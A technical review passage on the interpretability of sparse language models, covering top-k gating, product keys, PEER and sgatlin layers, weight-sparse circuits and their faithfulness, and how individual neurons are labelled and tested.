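The masks tested so far came from networks that could have used any of their neurons. Some researchers build language models that can use only a few neurons, or a few connections, from the start. If the same restriction applies in training and in use, there is nothing to harden afterwards and so no hardening gap. It is still an open question whether a list of the neurons or connections used explains an answer.

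### Keeping the k highest scores

The usual way to restrict a layer is top-k selection. Every neuron gets a score, and only the k neurons with the highest scores run. The table shows four neurons and two inputs, with k = 2.

| Neuron | Score, first input | On? | Score, second input | On? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | yes | 0.2 | no |
| B | 1.6 | no | 0.5 | yes |
| C | 1.7 | yes | −0.4 | no |
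| D | −0.3 | no | 0.3 | yes |

Neuron B is off when it scores 1.6 but on when it scores 0.5, because its gate also depends on the other neurons' scores. So the input may have excited a neuron that isn't on the list. The length of the list is also uninformative, because the builder set it by choosing k.

The model multiplies each selected neuron's output by its score, or by a number calculated from the score, which lets training adjust the scores. As with other closed gates, training on an input doesn't change the neurons that weren't selected for it.

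### Finding the winners with product keys

Scoring a million neurons one at a time would use up much of the computing power that skipping them saves. Product keys, a shortcut that Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoid this by arranging the neurons in a grid. Each row and each column gets a score, and a neuron's score is the sum of the two. Here are nine neurons, with the row and column scores in brackets:

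| | Column 1 (4) | Column 2 (3) | Column 3 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (5) | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Row 2 (2) | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Row 3 (1) | 5 | 4 | 1 |

To find the best two neurons, the layer:

1. scores the three rows and three columns
2. keeps the best two rows and the best two columns
3. adds up the four combinations, which gives 9, 8, 6 and 5
4. keeps the best two, 9 and 8.

This can't miss a winner, because any neuron in row 3 scores lower than the two neurons above it in rows 1 and 2.

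The row and column scores come from a query, a short list of numbers that the layer computes from its input. The layer compares the first half of the query with a learned "sub-key" for each row and the second half with one for each column. A 1,024 by 1,024 grid holds about a million neurons but needs only 2,048 of these comparisons, followed by 256 sums when k = 16.

The grid also affects which neurons are on together. Both winners in the example are in row 1, and a high row score helps every neuron in that row. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, found that neurons sharing a sub-key in a trained model tended to be on at the same time. Two neurons that often appear on the same list may do related work, or they may just share a sub-key.

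### From large experts to single neurons

Mixtures of experts normally select whole blocks of neurons. He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, shrank each expert to one neuron. The argument for doing so starts from a finding by Krajewski and colleagues (2024) that, for the same amount of computation per token, mixtures of experts predict text better when they combine many small experts than when they use a few large ones. The number of experts in use is:

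active experts = active parameters / parameters per expert

Raising this number without more computation requires smaller experts, and the smallest possible expert is a single neuron. A model that uses 128 neurons at a time could choose one expert of 128 neurons or 128 experts of one neuron each, and the second option allows far more combinations.

The resulting layer, called PEER, has 1,048,576 neurons. Eight queries select 16 neurons each, so at most 128 run for any token. PEER replaced only one layer in the middle of each model. The table compares perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, for models trained with the same amount of computation.

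| Middle layer | Smaller training budget | Larger training budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (all neurons run) | 23.84 | 18.31 |
| 128 large experts | 21.41 | 17.12 |
| PEER | 20.63 | 16.45 |

Neurons that are off most of the time evidently help. When the pool grew from about 16,000 neurons to a million while the number selected stayed the same, perplexity fell from 23.47 to 20.64. Nearly all of the million were selected at least once on the test text, though some were selected much more often than others.

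He designed PEER for efficiency, and the paper doesn't examine what the neurons do. One weakness of PEER's lists as explanations is that a selected neuron can still output nothing, because it applies an activation function such as ReLU or GELU.

### Linear neurons behind sparse gates

Schug's design, sgatlin (short for "sparsely gated linear neurons"), removes the activation function. A selected neuron computes a weighted sum of the layer's input and passes it on, scaled by its gate:

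output = sum over selected neurons of (gate × weighted sum of inputs × outgoing weights)

A selected neuron's gate is its score, so it isn't limited to the range from 0 to 1. Every unselected neuron has a gate of exactly 0. Each layer has 16 parallel channels with their own neurons, and each channel selects eight neurons per token, so the layer selects 128 in total. In the largest models, which have about 200,000 neurons per layer, less than 0.1% of these layers' parameters are active for any token.

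Once the gates are known, the layer is simple enough to write out. Suppose it has two inputs, which are 2 and 1, and has selected two neurons:

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Gate | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first + second = 3 | 0.5 | 2 | +3 |
| B | first − second = 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The output is 1. If the gates stay fixed, the two neurons reduce to a single formula:

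output = −1 × first input + 3 × second input

A full-sized layer likewise reduces to one table of weights that turns inputs into outputs. The table is low-rank, meaning that everything passes through a small number of intermediate values, here eight per channel and at most 128 in all. As in a ReLU network with fixed gates, each neuron's contribution to the layer's output is exact, and the contributions add up.

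The formula holds only while the gates are fixed, but the gates also depend on the input. Suppose A's gate is a quarter of the first input and B's gate is twice the second. If the first input rises from 2 to 3, the formula predicts an output of 0. But A's gate rises to 0.75, so the layer outputs 2. The linear formula therefore accounts for one token's output, but it can't predict the output for a different input, even one that selects the same neurons.

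### Why removing the activation function helps

Schug compared sgatlin with two ordinary designs, a mixture of experts and PEER, in models of up to 4 billion parameters and at four training budgets. Each design replaced the relevant layer throughout the model. Schug reports that sgatlin was competitive at every budget and that designs with more parameters per unit of computation generally did better.

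This is good evidence that such extreme selection doesn't ruin a language model, at least at this scale. Schug tuned the training settings on an ordinary SwiGLU model, which if anything put sgatlin at a disadvantage. On the other hand, the mixture of experts chose 2 of 16 experts, which is much coarser than Qwen3-30B-A3B's 8 of 128. Matching the number of calculations also doesn't equalize training time, because current chips are much better at dense calculations than at fetching scattered neurons.

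The next table shows what happened when Schug changed one part of a sgatlin model with 1.2 billion parameters, at the largest budget.

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| sgatlin | 18.19 |
| With PEER's method of choosing neurons | 18.30 |
| With SiLU added to each neuron | 20.64 |
| With GELU added | 20.84 |
| With ReLU added | 21.09 |

Adding an activation function made the model clearly worse. This is surprising, because a stack of purely linear layers can't do more than a single linear layer. Schug concludes that top-k selection provides all the non-linearity the layer needs. Multiplication probably helps too, since each neuron's output is the product of a gate and a sum that both depend on the input. ReLU may have done worst because it would set some of the few selected neurons to zero, leaving even fewer active.

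The result makes the mask easier to read, because ReLU would add a second gate after the first, as in TauGate. Without ReLU, a selected neuron contributes something unless its weighted sum or its score is zero.

### Gate patterns in children's stories

To see whether the gates form readable patterns, Schug trained a four-layer sgatlin model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories for children. Schug then recorded the gates for every token in 128 new stories and plotted them on a map that places similar gate patterns close together.

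The patterns formed clusters, some of which matched types of word. Punctuation marks had clusters of their own, and "is", "was" and "were" fell close together. Characters' names were near pronouns such as "he" and "she", which suggests that the layer's response depends partly on a word's role in the sentence. Other clusters had no obvious connection with the input word.

Schug also looked up the ten most similar gate patterns for each word in a new sentence about a dog named Max. For "dog", four of the ten came from other uses of "dog", and the rest from "bunny", "cat", "mouse", "robot" and two uses of "kitten". For "Max", most came from other names. For "wore", even the closest patterns were quite different and came from unrelated words such as "of" and "could".

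This is a practical way to describe a mask without labelling each neuron, but the clusters are weak evidence about what the gates do. The scores are weighted sums of the layer's input, so similar inputs tend to get similar gates whatever the layer has learned. If the layer's input already represents "dog" and "kitten" similarly, even random sub-keys might place them together. Schug does not report repeating the analysis with random sub-keys or mapping the layer's inputs instead of its gates, either of which would show how much the learned gates add.

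### Swapping gates between prompts

Schug's last experiment tested whether the gates affect the model's answer. It used pairs of words that often occur together in the stories, such as "turtle" and "slow". The model read the start of a sentence, such as "The turtle was", with gates recorded from a sentence about something else, such as a fire that "was hot". If the gates help to retrieve the fact, the model's answer should shift from "slow" towards "hot".

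Swapping gates can show whether they affect the answer, which reading them can't. The layer may use different neurons for the turtle and the fire, but the values those neurons process also differ, and either difference could produce the different answers. After a swap, the layer still processes the turtle's values but uses the neurons and gate strengths chosen for the fire, so any change in the answer must come from the gates.

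Schug measured how far the model moved:

share of the way = (preference after the swap − original preference) / (other sentence's preference − original preference)

"Preference" means the model's score for "slow" minus its score for "hot". If the preference is 3 for the turtle, −3 for the fire and 1.5 after the swap, the swap has moved it a quarter of the way from the turtle value to the fire value.

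The effects were moderate. The scale on the published chart ends at 0.5, so even swapping the gates in all four layers seems to have moved the model no more than about halfway. Swapping them at the noun had more effect than at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it processes the noun. Swapping the gates in the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but swapping them in all four had a much larger one. Schug suggests that some of the information lies outside these layers, for example in the values that represent each word when it enters the model.

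A moderate score is hard to interpret without another control. If the foreign gates only disrupt the model, so that it favors neither word, the preference drops from 3 to 0 and the formula gives (0 − 3)/(−3 − 3) = 0.5, even though the gates supplied no information about fire. Using gates from an unrelated third sentence would show how much of the effect is disruption. Reporting the model's scores for "slow" and "hot" separately would also help, because only a rise in "hot" suggests that the foreign gates supplied the new fact.

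The swap also changes which neurons are on and how strong their gates are. One could test the mask alone by running the neurons selected for the fire with the gate strengths the turtle sentence would have given them.

Even if the effect were large, the gating network would still need explaining. In sgatlin it is fairly simple, since each score is a weighted sum that someone can break down input by input. But only the eight highest-scoring neurons in a channel of up to 12,544 turn on, so explaining why one neuron is on means explaining why thousands of others scored lower. The inputs to those scores also come from earlier layers, whose own gates need explaining.

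### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead restricted the connections between neurons, so that each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places. Their models are small and write Python code.

After every training update, the researchers kept the largest weights in each table, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. If they kept half the weights, a table of 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 would become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. A weight at zero still gets a gradient, so it can return if a later update makes it large enough. The share of weights kept fell gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also restricted activations, though less severely, keeping the largest quarter at several points in each layer.

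Gao and colleagues found the mask for each task in a separate step after training. They froze the model and searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task. The parts, which they call nodes, include neurons, single channels within attention, and the places where a layer reads or writes the values that pass between layers.

Each node has a learned number between −1 and 1, and its gate is open if the number is positive. The gates are hard throughout the search, which uses a substitute gradient for them, as in the straight-through estimator. The search minimises task error plus a penalty for every open gate. The same mask applies to every example and token in the task, and each closed node is set to its average value over the model's training text.

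At the end of the search, Gao and colleagues change the number of open gates until the error is exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The length of the list therefore depends on the target error as well as on the model, and it can differ a lot from the number of gates that training left open. They also rescale the model's final scores, because the pruned model is often too confident or not confident enough, but they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

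The tests covered 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark. At the same error, the weight-sparse model needed about a sixteenth as many connections as an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The lists also passed both halves of the ablation test, since the listed nodes were enough for the task and removing them severely damaged performance.

### How one model closes a string

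In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. Gao and colleagues traced how one of their models gets this right, using just 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first neuron layer, two neurons combine the values that represent the opening marks. The results are a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of mark, and a "quote type classifier", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
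2. When the string is about to end, an attention head looks back for a token with a high quote detector value and finds the opening mark.
3. The head copies the quote type from that token to the current one.
4. A positive value raises the score for a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

This comes much closer to an explanation than a list of neurons does, because it includes the connections and what each value means. The mask is the same for both kinds of string, but the answer depends on the sign of the quote-type value, which a list of open gates doesn't include.

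Other nodes carry information in the size of their values. One has three different levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues tried restricting every node in their circuits to two values. This often worked, but not for every task, so on/off values are sometimes too crude even in models designed for readability.

The most convincing evidence comes from the node that tracks nested lists. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates nesting by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment. Predictions based on the mask would be unlikely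 to match the full model's errors if the mask had merely isolated a way to do the task that the full model doesn't use.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated this work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. But several tests suggested that the search had built circuits the model didn't use.

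One test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence with a male name, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The nonsense task was harder than the sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", which took about 10 nodes. Even so, the result shows that a small, accurate circuit doesn't prove that the model had learned the task.

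Some nodes also changed their roles. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original, so a label based on the pruned model would be wrong for the original.

In another test, the model had to choose the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names in the search examples always had different genders, so a circuit could match the first name's gender or choose the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough. Many chose the opposite of the second name's gender and failed when both names had the same gender. The original model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut.

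Normalisation may be part of the problem, because it can make up for a weakened signal here as it can in SWAN. If a circuit keeps only a few of the many nodes that each add a little to the right answer, normalisation amplifies their signal because so little else is left. Holding the scaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It improved performance on the same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

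Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, the method Gao and colleagues used. With averages, the pronoun task took about 100 nodes, and Drori thinks those circuits might have been more faithful. Drori acknowledges that the results are therefore a stronger objection to searching for the smallest circuit than to training with sparse weights. Gao and colleagues also note that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the nodes outside the circuit with values from other text, and that replacing them with averages is an easier test to pass.

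Gao and colleagues tuned the settings separately for every combination of model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time, and this much searching adds to the concern. Doing the same amount of tuning on a nonsense task would be a useful control for any mask found this way.

### Reading single weights without a task

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined when each weight matters across a model's usual text, without searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules describing those tokens. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should recover little.

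After checking the rules on new text, they found reliable ones for 15.0% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but most of the non-zero weights still lack a short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

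### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. However, keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights has proved hard.

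They therefore also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example worked less well, and they describe these results as preliminary.

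### Neurons inside mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts are already standard in large models, so it would be useful if their selectivity also made neurons easier to read. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested this on 12 language models with 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code. For each concept, the researchers picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without it, then trained a simple classifier on only those neurons. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 64, the concept isn't spread over many neurons.

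In mixtures of experts, a single neuron often came close to the best possible score, while ordinary models usually needed more. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts. For example, Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters with 1 billion active, scored higher than an ordinary model of the same total size from the same family.

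The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, though. Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer for each concept and, in mixtures of experts, the best expert. Qwen has 128 experts per layer, so its best result was chosen from 128 candidates per layer, compared with one in an ordinary model. They also tested each expert only on the tokens sent to it, which the gating network had already partly sorted.

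A high score shows that a neuron detects a concept, but not that it detects nothing else. For example, a neuron that responds to both LaTeX commands and French verbs could score perfectly on a test that compares only LaTeX with English prose. Herbst and colleagues say that some mixing of concepts probably remains.

Experiments with toy networks gave similar results, but with a loss of accuracy. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained networks to compress a long list of features and then reconstruct it. Splitting the same number of parameters among more experts reduced superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The ordinary network reconstructed the features more accurately because it used more superposition, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari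 and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean less overlap between features. Features can be free of overlap while each neuron still responds to several of them, so the result doesn't establish that each neuron has a single meaning.

Ordinary models can also yield short lists of neurons. Arora and colleagues' list for subject–verb agreement in Llama, an ordinary model, had only about 200. No one has yet compared such lists in ordinary models and mixtures of experts on the same tasks, with the same ablations. That comparison would test more directly whether selecting experts makes a computation easier to explain.

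## Saying what a firing neuron stands for

To read a mask, someone needs a label describing what each neuron on it does. This applies to the short lists of neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama and to the masks of models built to be sparse.

### Where labels come from

Most labels come from a neuron's strongest firings. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the passages where the neuron's output is highest and looks for what they share, as Balogh did in GPT-2 Small. Researchers can also use a language model for this last step, which makes it practical to label many neurons. Neuronpedia is a website for looking up parts of models. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists a November 2026 release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

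A neuron's outgoing weights can also supply a label. When a neuron fires, it multiplies a fixed list of weights by its output and adds the result to the values that pass between layers. Multiplying that list by the table that turns the model's final values into word scores shows which words the neuron makes more or less likely. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses both methods on OLMo-7B, an open language model.

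The two methods can give different labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label based on the text that fires this neuron leaves out "John". Someone who used that label to interpret a mask would miss the neuron's effect on the answer.

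### Testing a label on new text

People can find a common theme in almost any handful of passages, so a label should be tested by using it to predict where the neuron will fire in passages that weren't used to write it. High accuracy on this test can be misleading. Suppose a neuron is on in 100 of 1,000 passages, and its label fits 60 of those and 30 of the passages where the neuron is off. The label then predicts correctly for 930 passages, or 93%. But a reader of masks needs to know how often the label is right when a mask lists the neuron as on, which is only 60% of the time.

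Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, and write labels for them. They then gave the labels to a language model and tested them in several ways:

- **Detection.** The language model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, in a comparison with random text.
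- **Simulation.** It guessed the neuron's value at each token. Where the neuron fired strongly, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- **Writing.** It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is easy on random text. If a neuron fires for all American states but is labeled "Colorado", the label may still score well, because random passages seldom mention the other states. The writing test has a similar weakness, since it finds one thing that makes the neuron fire and can miss others. Simulation is more demanding because the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use.

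A different check, the "intruder" test, needs no label. *DUNE* (2026) uses it with a method for splitting up neurons that mix several meanings. A language model has to spot a passage that doesn't match among others that fire the neuron. If it can't, the passages that fire the neuron probably have little in common. The test therefore measures whether a good label is likely to exist, regardless of how well anyone wrote one.

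### Weak firing and strange text

Labels usually describe what a neuron responds to when it fires strongly, but a mask may count much weaker firing as on. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic. When it fires weakly, the text may be about other voyages or steam engines. A mask with a low cut-off would mark the "Titanic" neuron as on for all of these.

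Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their outputs are in the top or bottom 3% of their range across text. Removing the weakest 92.2% of outputs from the experts' neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Labels may therefore lose little by leaving out weak firing, but the mask must then leave it out too. Neuron 2 in GPT-2 Small passes Balogh's cut-off on most tokens, and a label based on its few strongest firings would cover only a small share of those tokens. A builder should test labels on firings sampled from the whole range above the mask's cut-off.

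The choice of text used to test labels also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, argues that researchers should test labels where a model might behave unexpectedly, because that is where labels are most valuable. It suggests including gibberish, odd tokens known to make models behave strangely, attempts to bypass safety training, and prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation should be more informative than reading the prompt.

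Researchers can also test labels by using them in a practical task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels, the passages that activated them most strongly and their effects on the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but generally beat keyword search, so the labels were evidently good enough to find relevant neurons.

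### Three features in two neurons

Sometimes no single label fits a neuron, because it fires for unrelated reasons. The standard explanation, since Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022, is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

Suppose a network has to recognise three topics (snow, tax and violins) with only two neurons. Snow turns on neuron 1, tax turns on neuron 2, and violins turn on both. The next layer calculates a score for each topic and recognises any topic whose score is above zero:

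- snow = neuron 1 − neuron 2
- tax = neuron 2 − neuron 1
- violins = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1

| Text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Snow | Tax | Violins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tax | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Violins | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snow and tax | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network gets every topic right as long as only one comes up at a time. Neuron 1 is on for both snow and violins, so knowing that it is on doesn't show which topic applies. Neuron 2 distinguishes them, because it is off for snow and on for violins. But if a text mentions both snow and tax, the mask is (1, 1), the same as for violins, and the network itself confuses the two. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

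### Do neurons in language models mix concepts?

The usual view is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) called neurons an unnatural unit for human understanding for this reason. The best-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Turner, Wu and Batson still took this view in August 2026, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

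Early attempts to label neurons often failed. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 study at Anthropic gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 points out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also helped find the circuit that researchers first presented as superposition, and argues that they misread it. The new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how much weak firing the audits include and on what counts as one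 job.

Image networks give more direct evidence. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no readable neurons. After Cammarata changed the network's design, but not its size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car. If lack of space caused the mixing, they should have mixed unrelated things instead. This is a good reason to doubt that superposition explains the old examples, although it rests on judgements of what is readable, and image networks may differ from language models.

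Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to gradual growth. One neuron detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history makes the combination less arbitrary, but someone reading a mask still can't tell which of the three turned the neuron on.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model rather than what makes them fire. They read each neuron's outgoing weights with the J-lens, which uses gradients averaged over many tokens to reveal the concepts at a model's intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some tokens give very noisy gradients that distort the lens's average.

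This 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. The "John" neuron adds one concept, so it isn't a mixture by Shone and Dunlap's standard, but it fires on both a password cracker and a Gospel, which are unrelated. Their result supports labels for what a neuron does to the output more than labels for why the neuron was on.

Tigges and colleagues tried to group firings by function. They traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later ones used it, then clustered the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than their others. Some had several, including a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

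Theory also gives reasons to expect fairly clean neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks language models probably use superposition in the values that pass between layers, where the need to save space is greater. But using it in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. Linsefors also points out that the method of Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer working pieces in a language model's neuron layers than there were neurons. Functions did share neurons in Bushnaq and colleagues' earlier toy network, so training can produce this kind of overlap, and the disagreement is over how much of it happens in language models.

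*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) found a lower share than Cammarata did. It tested whether each neuron in layers of 4,096 specialised in one cluster of inputs. With SwiGLU, about 249 neurons accounted for 99.9% of the total importance. About 58% of these were specialised, and 72% of the specialised ones fired mainly for their own cluster. About 41% of the important neurons therefore met both criteria, which together are a stricter and more mechanical standard than "one main job".

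### Many readable neurons can make an unreadable list

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a critical reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured the share of neurons that had to stay on for each token in 23 open models. It allowed prediction error to rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues' experiment.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
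| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The share fell with size in all four families of ordinary models, but the number of neurons rose. Nobody can read 286,000 labels, even if every one is accurate. Lists for a narrow task, like those of Arora and colleagues, can be far shorter.

The reply also questions how much of this selectivity comes from the neurons themselves. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the gating network sent them. But they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from sorting the tokens. The result may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which hasn't been checked this way yet and whose gating depends much less on which token comes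 in.

None of this tests the 90% estimate directly. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study that will test it, but as of early December 2026 the figure is based on Goodfire's own audits. There is already good evidence that strong firing is often readable. But even at 90%, about 20 neurons in a mask of 200 typical ones would have no single main job.

A builder can try to split a neuron that has several meanings. *DUNE* clusters the inputs that fire a neuron by how they contribute to it, then divides the neuron's incoming weights into subunits that add up to the original. Its language-model tests used two very small models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. A mask over such subunits could give each meaning its own entry.

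### A neuron can be on with either sign

Cammarata's estimate separates positive from negative outputs, and most masks don't. This hardly matters for ReLU, which never returns a negative number. It matters a great deal for SwiGLU, because SiLU acts on only one of the neuron's two sums (the gate sum below), and the other can make the output strongly negative:

| Gate sum | Other sum | SiLU of gate sum | Neuron's output |
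|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

The neuron is strongly on in the first two rows, but its effects are opposite. Its outgoing weights are fixed, so changing its output from 5.72 to −5.72 reverses the sign of its contribution.

Gerstner and Schütze found that neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B makes the word "when" more likely if its output is negative. The output is negative if the model isn't yet predicting "when" but time-related words are present. If those words are absent too, the output is positive and makes "when" even less likely. A single on/off entry would merge these two roles. A rule that counts only outputs above a positive cut-off, like the one Balogh used for GELU, would be worse, because it would leave out every case where the neuron promotes "when". It would also miss the "John" neuron's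 main role, since that neuron's gate is open only when its output is negative.

The simplest remedy is a mask with three values (+1, 0 and −1) and a separate label for each sign. Cammarata's estimate doesn't apply to an on/off mask, because a neuron with one clear function for each sign may have two functions in total. For many of the neurons Gerstner and Schütze studied, one sign had much larger outputs and was often easier to interpret, so the second label may not always be worth writing.

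A neuron's label has to include its effect, such as "raises *when*" or "lowers *when*", because a plus sign doesn't mean that the neuron supports the word in its label. Reversing the signs of both the outgoing weights and the weights behind the "other sum" swaps plus and minus but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

Gerstner and Schütze also compared neurons' incoming and outgoing weights across 12 models, which shows whether a neuron strengthens or weakens what it detects. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of neurons had an output clearly related to what they detected, rising to half in some of the early-middle layers. Most of these neurons strengthened what they detected, but those in the last few layers were more likely to weaken it. Two neurons that both respond most strongly to passages about reviews could therefore have opposite effects, with one promoting the word "review" and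 the other suppressing it.

Even a signed mask can merge different reasons for firing. Another OLMo neuron, number 9634 in layer 31, makes "again" more likely whenever its output is negative. Its strongest negative outputs occur when the gate is open, in text with no obvious link to "again". Weaker ones occur after words like "once", where "again" would fit, and the gate sum is slightly below zero. ReLU would have set the neuron's output to zero in the second case. Recording the signs of both sums would distinguish the two cases but would require up to four labels per neuron.

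Gerstner and Schütze chose their six main examples, all from the last few layers, because they were easy to interpret, and they haven't yet confirmed the roles by ablation. The sign arithmetic holds for every SwiGLU neuron, but it is unclear how many neurons have two strong and different roles.
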